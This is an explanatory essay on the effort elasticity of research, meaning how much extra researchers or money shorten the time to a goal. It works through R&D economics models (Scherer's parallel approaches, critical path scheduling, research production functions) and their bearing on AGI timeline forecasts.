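# How much does more research effort shorten the time to success? Estimating the elasticity

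## What the elasticity measures, and why it matters for counting years or researcher-years

More people or more money usually bring a research goal closer, but doubling the effort seldom halves the wait. The effort elasticity is the percentage by which the time needed to reach a goal falls when the effort put into it each year rises by 1%. By the mid-1960s, economists were studying the trade-off between time and cost in research and development for missiles and new industrial products. People who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, now need this elasticity for a different purpose.

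Suppose two forecasters both know that a field has worked towards a goal for sixty years without reaching it, and that its workforce has doubled every decade. One counts years. The coming decade will add ten years to the previous sixty, an increase of 17%, which gives her no strong reason to expect success soon. The other counts researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one researcher working for one year. If the first decade supplied one unit of work, the six decades supplied 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, or 63 in all. The coming decade will supply 64, more than the field's whole history. The forecasters have the same facts but disagree about whether extra researchers shorten the wait.

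The choice changes forecasts. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 4% when he counted calendar years and about 8% when he counted researcher-years. The choice matters more the faster effort grows, since a workforce that doubles every year does more work in its next year than in all its earlier years together. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, the number of employees at some leading AI companies at least doubles every year, and the capital they receive triples.

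### Effort, time and the elasticity between them

Write r for the effort rate, the people or inflation-adjusted money that a field puts into a goal per year, and T for the time to success, the calendar time from the start of work until the field reaches the goal. The effort elasticity, ε, connects them:

T ∝ r^(−ε)

If research effort r rises by 1%, the time to success T falls by about ε%. At ε = 1, the goal takes a constant number of researcher-years, so twice as many people finish in half the time. At ε = 0, it takes a constant number of calendar years and extra people don't shorten it, as when doctors must follow patients for five years to learn whether a treatment's effects last. Here is what four values of ε imply for a project that would take 20 years at its original level of effort.

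| ε | Duration with double effort | Duration with tenfold effort | Researcher-years used with tenfold effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years | 10 times the original |
| 0.36 | 15.6 years | 8.7 years | 4.4 times |
| 0.5 | 14.1 years | 6.3 years | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 2 years | the same |

The last column follows because total work is r × T, which grows as r^(1−ε). Between the two extremes, more research effort per year shortens the time to success but increases the total work needed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes the extra work to duplication: people working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so doubling research input less than doubles the rate of progress.

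Since nobody knows in advance when research will succeed, T must be an expected or median time. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, distinguished the expected time to completion from the longest time a plan could take if every early attempt failed, and thought that decision-makers probably care more about the expected time. The elasticity of the expected time need not equal the elasticity of the longest time.

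The formula also assumes that effort stays at one level from the first day. If effort changes, the speed of research can be modeled as depending on r^ε. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory this way, with computing power as the effort. At ε = 1/2, an illustrative value rather than a measured one, four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. Speed in the model also depends on how capable the laboratory's systems already are, but if computing power is constant over time, having four times as much still halves the time to any given capability.

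When research effort grows, progress depends on effective effort, the running total of r^ε over time, so it matters when the growth happens. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the 20-year project doubles its staff after ten years. The remaining ten years shrink to about seven, and the whole project takes about 17 years. Doubling the staff from the start would have shortened it to about 14.

Effective effort puts the two forecasters on one scale. The forecaster who counts years in effect assumes ε = 0, and the forecaster who counts researcher-years assumes ε = 1. For the field whose workforce doubles every decade, the coming decade adds 17% to past effort at ε = 0 and 102% at ε = 1. It adds 37% at ε = 0.36 and 47% at ε = 0.5, so even an elasticity of one half gives an answer somewhat closer to the count of years than to the count of researcher-years.

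### Yearly effort, total budget and the price of haste

Few of the older studies report ε. In *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) analysed 29 product innovations using the "elasticity of cost with respect to time", which measures how much a project's total cost rises when its managers want it finished sooner. A study might instead compare project durations with total budgets. All three measures are valid, but they are not interchangeable.

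A project might take 100 researchers ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years, but take 800 researchers five years, or 4,000 researcher-years. Halving the time requires eight times the effort per year, so ε is 1/3, because the cube root of 8 is 2. It also requires four times the total budget, so the elasticity of time with respect to budget is 1/2. Total cost rises as the inverse square of time, so the cost–time elasticity, η, is 2. Doubling the staff would cut the duration by 21%. Someone who mistook the budget elasticity for ε would predict a cut of 29%, and someone who mistook η for ε would predict a cut of 75%.

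Converting η into ε takes three lines. Let C be total cost. By definition η is the percentage rise in C for a 1% cut in T, so

C ∝ T^(−η)

Effort per year is total cost divided by duration:

r = C/T ∝ T^(−(1+η))

Solving for T gives T ∝ r^(−1/(1+η)), and comparison with the definition of ε gives

ε = 1/(1+η)

| η | ε | Total cost if time halves | Effort per year if time halves | Elasticity of time with respect to budget (1/η) |
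|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 4 times | 1.00 |
| 1.75 | 0.36 | 3.4 times | 6.7 times | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4 times | 8 times | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 16 times | 32 times | 0.25 |

When η is 0, finishing sooner adds nothing to the total cost and ε is 1. When η exceeds 1, total cost rises faster than time falls and ε is below one half. It is easy to forget the 1 in the denominator of ε = 1/(1 + η), and the resulting error is largest when η is low. At η = 1, doubling the total budget halves the time, but yearly effort quadruples because twice the budget is spent in half the time. Someone who overlooks this could mistake the halved time for proof that researcher-years are constant.

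The conversion is reliable only to the extent that spending is proportional to the amount of research done. A laboratory that hires quickly may have to pay overtime or outbid its rivals, so part of the extra spending goes to higher wages rather than more research. In that case ε is lower when measured in money than in people. Rent and other costs that accumulate each year have the opposite effect. Scherer allowed that speeding up a very slow project might even make it cheaper, for instance because specialised equipment or talent is available on good terms only above a certain scale. In that range η is negative and ε exceeds 1. He doubted, though, that such effects would outweigh the general tendency for speed to raise costs.

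### Why a 10% speed-up does not predict a tenfold increase

The relation T ∝ r^(−ε) applies the same elasticity to every change in staffing, from small to enormous. This is a convenient assumption with no law behind it. Managers who estimate what it would cost to finish 10% earlier know about small changes to their own plan, but little about larger ones.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, illustrates how far the extrapolation can go wrong. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. If a share p of the work divides perfectly among N workers and the rest must run in sequence, the job takes (1 − p) + p/N of its original time. If p is one half, 10% more workers cut the time by 4.5%, while a constant elasticity of 0.5 predicts 4.7%, a difference too small for any survey of real projects to detect. Ten times the workers cut the time by 45%, while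 the constant elasticity predicts 68%. With a hundred times the workers, the cut is just under 50% and the prediction is 90%.

The project's duration can't fall below a minimum, the time it would take even with unlimited resources, which in this example is half the original time. The elasticity shrinks as the duration approaches that minimum. At the original staffing, 1% more workers cut the time by about 0.5%, but after a tenfold increase, a further 1% cuts it by only 0.09%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that research in general will run into the same limit, with almost nothing useful for additional researchers to do because progress must wait for experiments that can only run one after another.

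Scherer showed that, under a wide range of assumptions, expected cost rises at an increasing rate as managers shorten the expected time. This is also true of a curve with a constant η, so his analysis does not settle which curve is right. An elasticity is safe to extrapolate only if the percentage response stays the same along the curve, and checking that takes observations far apart on it. Extrapolating from small increases in effort can understate the effect of large ones as well as overstate it. If a field mainly lacks an instrument that costs three times its annual budget, raising the budget by 10% may achieve very little, while raising it tenfold may achieve a great deal.

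Davidson used a growth rate of about 11% a year for the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the workforce roughly 800 times between 1956 and 2020. To convert that history into effective effort, a forecaster needs an elasticity that holds over nearly three orders of magnitude. A manager's judgement about a slightly faster schedule covers only a small part of that range.

### Difficulty as a hidden common cause

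Comparing the staffing and durations of finished projects is an unreliable way to measure ε, because sponsors tend to give more people to harder problems, and harder problems take longer whoever works on them.

If a comparison of projects leaves out difficulty, extra researchers can appear to slow the work down. Suppose an easy project has 100 researchers and takes two years, and a hard one has 400 and takes eight. The hard project has four times as many researchers and takes four times as long, yet both projects may follow T = D × r^(−ε) with ε = 0.5, where T is the time to success, D is difficulty and r is the number of researchers. In that case, the hard project would have taken 16 years with only 100 researchers.

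The bias can also run the other way. If sponsors put more money into goals that already look close, quick success follows generous funding that did little to cause it, and the estimate of ε is too high. Staffing can also respond to delays. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* summarises it as a quadratic increase in communication overhead. Such a project is recorded as having a large staff and a long duration, partly because the late hiring slowed it down and partly because it was already late when the hiring began.

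The way effort is calculated can also distort the estimate. Analysts often divide total cost by duration to get effort per year, which puts duration on both sides of the comparison. If a set of projects all cost the same and their durations differ only through luck, the longer projects will show lower spending per year. A regression of log duration on log yearly spending will then give ε = 1 exactly, even though effort had no effect on duration.

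Scherer called estimating the time–cost trade-off empirically "exceptionally difficult", because research projects can seldom be repeated under controlled conditions. One remedy is to trace a time–cost curve for a single project, as Mansfield and colleagues did for the innovations they studied. This holds difficulty constant, but most points on such a curve describe schedules that nobody followed. Randomly assigning extra help also addresses the problem, but mainly for tasks much smaller than the goals forecasters care about.

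Difficulty may also alter the elasticity itself. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, which covers twenty projects to set up manufacturing plants abroad with American technology, found higher cost–time elasticities for large projects and for technology that no firm had yet commercialised. A higher η means a lower ε, so extra spending shortened those projects proportionally less. The sample is small and building a plant is not research, but if the pattern carries over, an average taken from ordinary development work will overstate how much extra effort hastens a goal nobody has reached before.

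## Models of trying many approaches at once

Hidden differences in difficulty distort comparisons of finished projects, so some economists have instead derived the trade-off between time and cost from assumptions about how research succeeds. They often start with a problem that has many possible solutions, each unlikely to work. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives two examples. By the usual account, Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and in 1934 the chemical company DuPont synthesised 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon. A laboratory can work through such a list one item at a time, or hire more people and test many at once.

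### Sixty approaches with a 5% chance each

Scherer modelled this choice in 1966. A sponsor has N approaches to a problem. Each has the same probability of success, p, costs the same amount, M, and takes exactly one period, which could be a month or five years. The approaches succeed or fail independently, and one success solves the problem. The sponsor stops after the first period with a success, or once all N approaches have failed.

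Write q = 1 − p for the chance that a single approach fails, and r for the number of approaches the sponsor runs in each period. If r is the same in every period, Scherer's formulas reduce to these:

Probability of success = 1 − q^N

Expected time = 1 + q^r + q^(2r) + … + q^(N−r) = (1 − q^N)/(1 − q^r)

Expected cost = M × r × expected time

The project fails only if all N approaches fail, which has probability q^N. The first period always takes place. The second takes place only if all r approaches in the first have failed, which has probability q^r, the third takes place with probability q^(2r), and so on. The sponsor pays for r approaches in every period that takes place.

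Scherer often used the case of 60 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. The project then has a 95% chance of success no matter how the sponsor spreads the work over time. The figures below are calculations from his formulas, with cost measured as the number of approaches paid for.

| Approaches per period | Expected time (periods) | Expected cost (approaches) | Elasticity (ε) from the row above |
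|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | |
| 5 | 4.2 | 21.1 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 29.7 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 0.36 |

A sponsor with sixty approaches to try, who tests them one at a time and stops at the first success, pays for 19 on average. Launching all sixty together produces three successes on average, although one would have been enough. The sponsor then also pays for the other 41 approaches, which an earlier success would have made unnecessary.

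Most earlier analyses had assumed diminishing returns, on the grounds that each extra person on a single task achieves less than the one before. Scherer's model produces diminishing returns without that assumption. All the teams in it are equally good and don't interfere with one another, but ε still falls below 1 because the sponsor doesn't know in advance which approach will work.

### Why distant goals keep the elasticity high

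The fall from 0.94 to 0.36 follows from the chance of success in each period. Call that chance P, so that P = 1 − q^r. Differentiating the formula for expected time gives the elasticity for a small change in effort:

ε = −(1 − P) × ln(1 − P) / P

ε is 0.97 at P = 5%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0.26 at 90%. When success in the current period is already likely, trying more approaches can shorten the wait only a little, because every approach still takes a full period.

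If one approach takes five years and the whole field has a 10% chance of success in any five-year period, ε is about 0.95, and counting researcher-years is nearly right. An early success would make some of the parallel work unnecessary, but for a distant goal this waste is too small to lower ε to 0.5 or 0.36. If the true elasticity is that low, something else must be lowering it, perhaps a shortage of good ideas or teams repeating one another's work.

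Scherer counted a project as completed even if it was abandoned without success. This doesn't affect the elasticities in the table, because every row has the same 60 approaches and the factor 1 − q^N cancels out. It does matter when a faster plan also contains fewer approaches. In 2011, Scherer calculated the most profitable number of approaches for plans of different lengths, giving each approach a 1% chance of success. The best one-year plan ran 108 approaches and failed 34% of the time. The best four-year plan ran 66 a year, ended after 1.92 years on average and failed 7% of the time. Comparing only yearly effort and average duration gives an elasticity of 1.3, but that is partly because unsuccessful projects end sooner under the one-year plan.

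The cheapest way to reach a given chance of success by a given date is to try few approaches at first and more in later periods. For sixty approaches over six periods, Scherer calculated that the cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. It leaves most of the work until late because an early success would make that work unnecessary. Compared with running ten in each period, this saves only 3.3% of the expected cost, and by his formulas it lengthens the expected time to success from 2.4 periods to 2.9. For a sponsor who cares about the average wait, he found that a slightly declining schedule is only a little better than an even one. The even schedule is therefore a fair basis for estimating ε.

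### When approaches differ, teach or overlap

Real approaches differ in how promising they are, which reduces the gain from working in parallel. Suppose two approaches together have a 75% chance of success. If each has a 50% chance, trying them in turn takes 1.5 periods on average. If the better one has a 70% chance and the worse one about 17%, trying the better one first takes only 1.3 periods on average. Running both at once takes one period in either case. Doubling the effort therefore gives an elasticity of 0.58 when the approaches are equal and 0.38 when they are not. Scherer proved that, for the same number of approaches and the same overall chance of success, trying them in turn, best first, is quicker when their probabilities are unequal, so running them all at once saves less time.

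Learning has a similar effect. A failed experiment may show which approach to try next, but a sponsor who starts every approach on the first day cannot use that information. Suppose that the chance of success per approach rises from 5% to 10% once ten approaches have failed, and that the sponsor keeps trying until one succeeds. Working on one approach at a time then takes 14 periods on average, compared with 20 without learning, while running sixty at a time takes about 1.05 periods in either case. Learning therefore lowers ε, measured over the range from one to sixty approaches at a time, from 0.72 to 0.63.

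Some influences work in the opposite direction. Teams working at the same time may exchange ideas, and competition may make them try harder. Scherer acknowledged that there was little evidence, but he expected researchers to gain more from finished work than from parallel work still in progress, and he thought that competition motivates best with only a few competitors. He also observed that parallel teams within one organisation tend to follow the approach its leading professionals favour. His example was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which absorb heat as a missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere.

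If teams choose similar approaches, a field with twice as many teams doesn't explore twice as many ideas. In Scherer's "dartboard experiment" of 2011, each throw stood for a research project, each of the board's 100 cells for a possible payoff, and a second hit on the same cell added nothing. About 36 of 100 random throws were duplicates, because the throwers didn't coordinate, even though they didn't imitate one another. This is consistent with elementary probability, by which 50 random throws cover about 40 cells on average and 100 cover about 63. Doubling the throws therefore yields only about 60% more distinct results. If the chance of success depends on the number of distinct results, that doubling has an elasticity of about 0.68.

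Imitation makes the duplication worse. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, called it "unsatisfactory" to assume, as earlier models had, that the risks of different projects are independent. Scientists of similar ability who pursue similar projects tend to succeed together, and the second success is worth little. Historians have documented many simultaneous discoveries but seldom record the failures, so their lists probably understate how much effort researchers duplicate. Dasgupta and Maskin also showed that when the winner takes most of the reward, rivals choose projects that are more alike than society would want. Extra effort may therefore shorten the wait less among competing companies than in a coordinated programme of the same size.

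Some links between approaches lower ε, but not all do. Overlap lowers it because ten teams that test nearly the same alloy in the same year learn little more than one team would, whereas ten teams working in successive years could each avoid what had already failed. An obstacle that defeats every approach on the list need not lower ε, because it slows sequential work as well as parallel work.

Approaches can also be negatively correlated. Dasgupta and Maskin noted that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to solve a problem, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. If exactly one of sixty approaches works, trying them in turn takes 30.5 periods on average, compared with 19.1 in Scherer's case, where several may work. Trying them all at once still takes one period, so the elasticity over the whole range is 0.83 instead of 0.72.

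Additional successes can also be useful, because a sponsor with several working solutions can pick the best. Scherer calculated that fifty approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 92% chance of producing at least one success and a 10% chance of producing five or more. If the goal requires a good solution rather than just an adequate one, parallel work is worth more than the time it saves in reaching the first success.

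### When a second attempt pays for itself

In Scherer's basic model, a faster plan always costs more. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson published an example in which going faster at first costs nothing extra. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor, with a 40% chance that it is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. If several designs are good, the air force picks one.

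The table shows what these assumptions imply. Scherer reported the first three rows of costs and times, and the rest are calculations from the same assumptions.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Average spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $1.22 million |
| One prototype only | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $1.55 million |
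| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $1.73 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $1.95 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.20 million |

The second prototype costs $10 million but raises the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million in later development on average. It therefore lowers the total cost while speeding up the project. ε is about 1.2 between one prototype and two, 0.74 between two and three, and 0.49 between three and four. Further prototypes can never shorten the project to less than 40 months.

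Scherer objected that Nelson had left out a cheaper option. The air force could build one prototype, abandon it if the design proved poor, and try another. Making up to three attempts in sequence costs less than any of the parallel plans but takes longer. Building two prototypes at once takes 23% less time than the sequential plan and costs 9% more, so there is again a trade-off between time and cost, with an elasticity of about 0.74.

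Nelson invented these figures as an illustration, and the elasticity above 1 depends on prototypes being cheap. In an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson recommended parallel work most clearly where the technical advance is large, the best design is very uncertain, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Extra effort is therefore likely to be most productive during early exploration, before the expensive work begins.

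### Success as a hazard rate

Attempts to solve a long-standing research problem end at different times, so economists who study races between firms use a hazard rate, the chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far. If the hazard rate stays constant at h, the expected time to success is 1/h. A hazard rate of 5% a year means an expected wait of 20 years.

If each additional researcher adds the same amount to the hazard h, then h = k × r, where r is the effort rate and k is a constant. The expected time to success is then 1/(k × r), and ε is exactly 1. Scherer's model approaches this case as trials become shorter and each becomes less likely to succeed. He noted that p could equally be the chance of success from one man-year of research, which makes each researcher-year one trial.

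For any other relation between effort and hazard,

ε = r × h′(r)/h(r)

where h′(r) is the increase in the hazard from one more unit of effort. If the hazard grows as the square root of effort, ε is 0.5. More generally, ε is below 1 whenever h starts from zero and is concave, meaning that each addition to effort raises the hazard by less than the one before.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, used this idea to model a race between firms. Each firm spends an amount x and receives a hazard h(x), and the first to succeed wins the prize. Loury allowed the hazard to rise at an increasing rate while spending is low, but assumed that it eventually flattens. ε can therefore exceed 1 for a small laboratory. It equals 1 at the level of spending where hazard per dollar is highest, and is below 1 beyond that level.

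Loury's firms succeed or fail independently, so their hazards add up. With n identical firms that each spend x, the expected time to the first success is 1/(n × h(x)). The effect of extra effort therefore depends on whether it creates new teams or enlarges existing ones. If h grows as the square root of x, quadrupling one firm's spending halves the expected wait, but dividing the same total equally among four firms cuts it to a quarter. The advantage of separate firms comes entirely from the assumption that they never duplicate one another, which Dasgupta and Maskin criticised.

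The timing of payments also affects how to interpret the elasticity of h(x). In Loury's model, firms pay once, at the start. If that payment buys a laboratory of a given size, the elasticity is ε. If it is the whole research budget, the elasticity is the budget elasticity, 1/η, which has to be converted to ε. For example, a hazard proportional to the total budget gives an ε of only 0.5.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, reformulated Loury's model so that firms pay continuously until one of them succeeds. With this change, each firm spends more when more rivals enter, whereas in Loury's model each spends less. Their x is a rate of spending, so the elasticity of h(x) is ε directly, and the model gives a reason to expect it to be below 1. A firm that chooses its spending to maximise profit, and at least breaks even, must operate where h is greater than x × h′, which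 means that ε is less than 1. If doubling the spending always doubled the hazard, a firm that found the race worth entering would want to expand without limit. This argument concerns one firm's marginal spending. It doesn't establish whether ε is 0.9 or 0.3, or how much a whole field gains when new firms join.

None of these results requires a constant hazard. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, separated money from the effort it buys. Spending m dollars a year produces g(m) units of effort a year, and the chance of having succeeded depends on the total effort so far. If success requires an unknown Z units of effort, the project takes Z/g(m) years at steady spending, so the elasticity depends only on g, however uncertain Z may be. Kamien and Schwartz assumed that g is concave and has an upper limit. Concavity makes ε less than 1, and the upper limit makes ε shrink towards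 zero as spending rises and the project approaches its minimum duration. If g(m) = m/(1 + m), for instance, ε is 0.5 at m = 1 and 0.1 at m = 9.

Loury did not estimate the curve h, and Kamien and Schwartz did not estimate g, although they cited Scherer's empirical studies in support of its shape. Scherer chose the values of p and N in his examples rather than measuring them. These economists mostly wanted to know how much a firm should spend and how rivalry changes the answer, so a plausible shape was enough. A forecaster needs the value of ε, which in these models is either assumed or derived from inputs that nobody measured.

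The models help interpret data from real projects. Kamien and Schwartz proved that, under their assumptions, a firm's best plan is to increase its spending steadily until somebody succeeds. Lucky projects end early, while spending is still low, and unlucky ones continue into the years of higher spending. Among finished projects, those with the highest average spending would therefore have taken the longest, even if every one of them would have taken longer still on a smaller budget.

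## Models of accumulating progress and steps that must run in sequence

When a search needs only one success among many candidates, a laboratory with enough people can try them all at once. Other goals require steps that must be done in order. For example, a plant breeder can't cross the second generation before the first has flowered, however many assistants she hires.

### A fixed serial part

The simplest model of such a project splits its duration in two:

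T = S + W/r

S is the serial time in years, which more effort cannot shorten. W is the work that people can divide among themselves, and r is the effort rate. The table uses S = 5 and W = 25, so the project lasts 30 years at an effort rate of 1.

| Effort (r) | Serial years | Divisible years | Total (T) | Elasticity (ε) | Effort used (r × T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 0.83 | 30 |
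| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 0.71 | 35 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.33 | 75 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.05 | 525 |

Increasing effort by 1% shortens the divisible part by about 1% and does not change the serial part, so ε is the divisible part's share of the total, (W/r)/(S + W/r). At an effort of 10, two-thirds of the remaining duration is serial and ε has dropped to one third. The last column assumes that the field pays everyone throughout, including in years when most of them can only wait.

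This is Amdahl's law measured in years. Serial steps take up a sixth of the original 30 years, so by the formula in *The Novelty Bottleneck* the project can never run more than six times faster. As a counterpoint, the paper cites Gustafson's law, which applies when people use extra capacity to take on more problems instead of finishing one sooner. A growing research field may well do the same. Its output of papers could then rise in proportion to its staff while the date it reaches a particular goal hardly changes.

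The time saved by extra effort also depends on when the serial step falls, even if S, W and the time left at the original effort are the same. Suppose a field works for 15 years at an effort of 1, and then a sponsor multiplies the effort by ten. If the serial step comes last, 10 years of divisible work and 5 serial years remain, and the field finishes in 6 years. If the serial step comes first, it is already complete, so all 15 remaining years of work are divisible and the field finishes in 1.5 years.

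### Many tasks and the critical path

Most projects have many tasks, some done in sequence and some side by side. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) described a way to find which tasks determine the finishing date. They developed it for DuPont, which wanted to use computers to help schedule plant construction.

The planner draws each job as an arrow and joins the arrows in the order the work requires. A job can start only when every job leading into it is complete, so its earliest start is the latest of their finishing times. Calculating these times from the first job to the last gives the shortest possible duration of the project. The longest chain of jobs is the critical path, and a delay to any job on it delays the project by the same amount. Every other job has some float, which is the time it can slip without delaying the project. The method has long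 been routine, and *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, tells programmes to confirm that their critical path is valid and their float reasonable.

Suppose an observatory needs a dome, which takes 6 months to build, and a mirror, which takes 10. Builders can work on both at once, but testing takes another 4 months and can't start until both are finished. The project takes 14 months, and the dome could finish up to 4 months late without delaying it. Doubling the number of people on the dome cuts its time to 3 months, but the project still takes 14 because testing has to wait for the mirror. Doubling the number on the mirror instead cuts its time by 5 months, but shortens the project by only 4, to 10 months, because testing then has to wait for the dome.

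Kelley and Walker added costs. Each job has a normal duration, at which its direct cost is lowest, and a "crash" duration, which is the shortest possible. Their computer program began with every job at its normal duration, then shortened whichever critical jobs saved time most cheaply. As the project became shorter, more chains of jobs became critical, so the program had to speed up several jobs to save each further week. It stopped when more spending could no longer save time, and the project's duration at that point is the network's equivalent of S.

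Kelley and Walker's first full test was a new chemical plant costing $10 million, which they divided into 393 jobs. The program found a schedule two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost, and another two months shorter for 1% more in direct costs. Only the critical jobs, about 10% of the total, needed hurrying. They gave the authorised duration only as N months. If N was 24, the second saving shortened the schedule from 22 months to 20, which implies a cost–time elasticity η of about 0.1 and an ε of about 0.9. If N was 36, ε was about 0.86.

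These values are high because the program allocated extra money only where it would save time. They also come from computed schedules that DuPont did not use to run the project, and they assume that the cost of speeding up each job rises linearly with the time saved. Kelley and Walker acknowledged that the two free months may have been padding in the original estimate.

In *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), Walker recalled that managers of the time responded to a suspected delay by adding workers everywhere, a habit he called "commonplace and stupid". An earlier test on a network of 61 jobs had cut almost a month at trivial cost, and the first reductions in time on other projects proved similarly cheap. The paper also credits CPM with reducing the downtime for overhauls at a DuPont plant in Louisville by about 25%. That gain came from better planning and can occur without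 any rise in effort, so it is not an estimate of ε.

A shortage of labour can lengthen a project by proportionally less than the shortfall. One of Kelley and Walker's schedules called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. Rearranging the jobs to suit 8 mechanics lengthened the critical path by only about 20%, presumably because many of the jobs could wait without delaying the whole project.

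Nobody can draw such a network for a distant research goal. Kelley and Walker wanted to extend their method to applied research, where job durations are uncertain, but they could not find a satisfactory measure of how critical a job is in that case. Suppose two tasks run side by side and each takes either one year or three, with equal probability. Finishing both takes 2.5 years on average, and nobody knows in advance which will finish last. Halving the duration of one task reduces that average to 2.1 years, and halving both reduces it to 1.25. Spreading money widely is easier to justify when the critical path is unknown, although some of it will still go to tasks that could have waited.

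### The research production function

Economists who study growth usually leave out individual tasks. They describe research as adding to a level of technology, at a rate given by a research production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, such as the yield of a crop or the efficiency of an algorithm, and dA/dt is its increase per year. L is research effort per year, the same quantity as r. The constant δ converts effort into progress. The parallel-effort exponent λ determines how much the rate of progress rises when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the rate if λ is 1 and raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next advance. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first.

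The time to a fixed target follows from the equation. Let the field start at level A₀ and succeed at level A₁, with constant effort. First move everything that contains A to one side:

A^(−φ) dA = δ L^λ dt

Then add up both sides from the start until success:

(A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)) / (1 − φ) = δ L^λ T

The left side depends only on the start, the target and φ. (If φ is exactly 1, it becomes ln(A₁/A₀).) Call it D, for difficulty, and solve for T:

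T = D / (δ L^λ)

T is therefore proportional to L^(−λ), so ε = λ and φ has dropped out.

For example, suppose A rises from 1 to 10, with δ and L both equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5. This takes 4.3 years if φ is 0.5 and 49.5 years if φ is −1. Doubling the effort cuts both durations by 29%, to 3.1 and 35 years. In this model, whether new ideas are becoming harder to find greatly affects how long it takes to reach a goal, but not the percentage by which extra effort shortens that time. The same is true if progress feeds back into research, as when better AI systems do more of the research. If effective effort per year is L × A^σ, where σ measures the feedback, the same steps give T ∝ L^(−λ).

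Measured values of λ come mostly from national and industry research statistics, and studies write the equation in different ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the proportional growth rate of technology instead of its absolute increase, with an exponent β equal to 1 − φ. It assumes a λ of 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort makes research only about 30 times faster.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces L with a combination of researchers and computing power, because AI research needs both. ε then depends on which input rises. If both rise together, ε is λ, provided that doubling both doubles the combined input. If only researchers increase, ε is λ multiplied by the percentage by which the combined input rises for each 1% more researchers. If λ is 0.75 and that percentage is 0.5, ε is about 0.38. In the extreme case where each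 researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power and none is spare, extra researchers achieve nothing.

In one version of that model, the useful quantity is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest AI model. As the largest models grow, the same research computers can run fewer of these experiments. Researchers can recover some of the loss by learning from smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of the full scale carried over accurately, the company could run a thousand times as many experiments.

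A production function with a constant λ sets no minimum on how long a project takes. At λ = 0.5, a million times the effort would make research a thousand times faster, so a 20-year project would take about a week.

### When effort is already growing

The result ε = λ assumes constant effort, but most fields that interest forecasters are growing. Suppose effort starts at L₀ and grows continuously at rate g, so that after t years it is L₀e^(gt). Success arrives when the running total of L^λ reaches D/δ:

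L₀^λ × (e^(λgT) − 1) / (λg) = D/δ

Now compare a field whose effort is m times as large at every date. It must reach the same total, and it does so at an earlier time T′:

m^λ × (e^(λgT′) − 1) = e^(λgT) − 1

T′ = (1/λg) × ln[1 + m^(−λ) × (e^(λgT) − 1)]

If λgT is large, and the goal is still distant even for the larger field, both of the 1s in the last line make little difference. The logarithm is then close to λgT − λ ln(m), and dividing by λg gives

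T′ ≈ T − ln(m)/g

λ has cancelled. A field that is always m times larger has, at every date, the effort that the smaller field will have ln(m)/g years later. It therefore runs that many years ahead, apart from the small amount of work that the smaller field did in its earliest years. At 11% growth, about the rate that Davidson used for the number of AI researchers, a field twice as large is 6.3 years ahead, and one ten times as large is 20.9 years ahead.

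A programme that begins midway is different, because it raises effort from now on but can't supply the work that a larger field would already have done. Let success be 20 years away on the current path, with g = 11% and λ = 0.5, and let a sponsor multiply all future effort by ten. Restart the clock at the day the programme begins, so that T = 20. Then λg is 0.055, λgT is 1.1, and

e^1.1 − 1 = 2.004

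2.004 / √10 = 0.634

T′ = ln(1.634) / 0.055 = 8.9 years

The programme saves 11 years rather than 21. The next table shows both calculations for three values of λ. The middle column is for a field that would have succeeded after 80 years but is instead ten times larger from its first day.

| λ | Years from the start to success, if effort is always ten times larger (otherwise 80) | Years left, if effort rises tenfold now (otherwise 20) |
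|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 59.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 5.4 |

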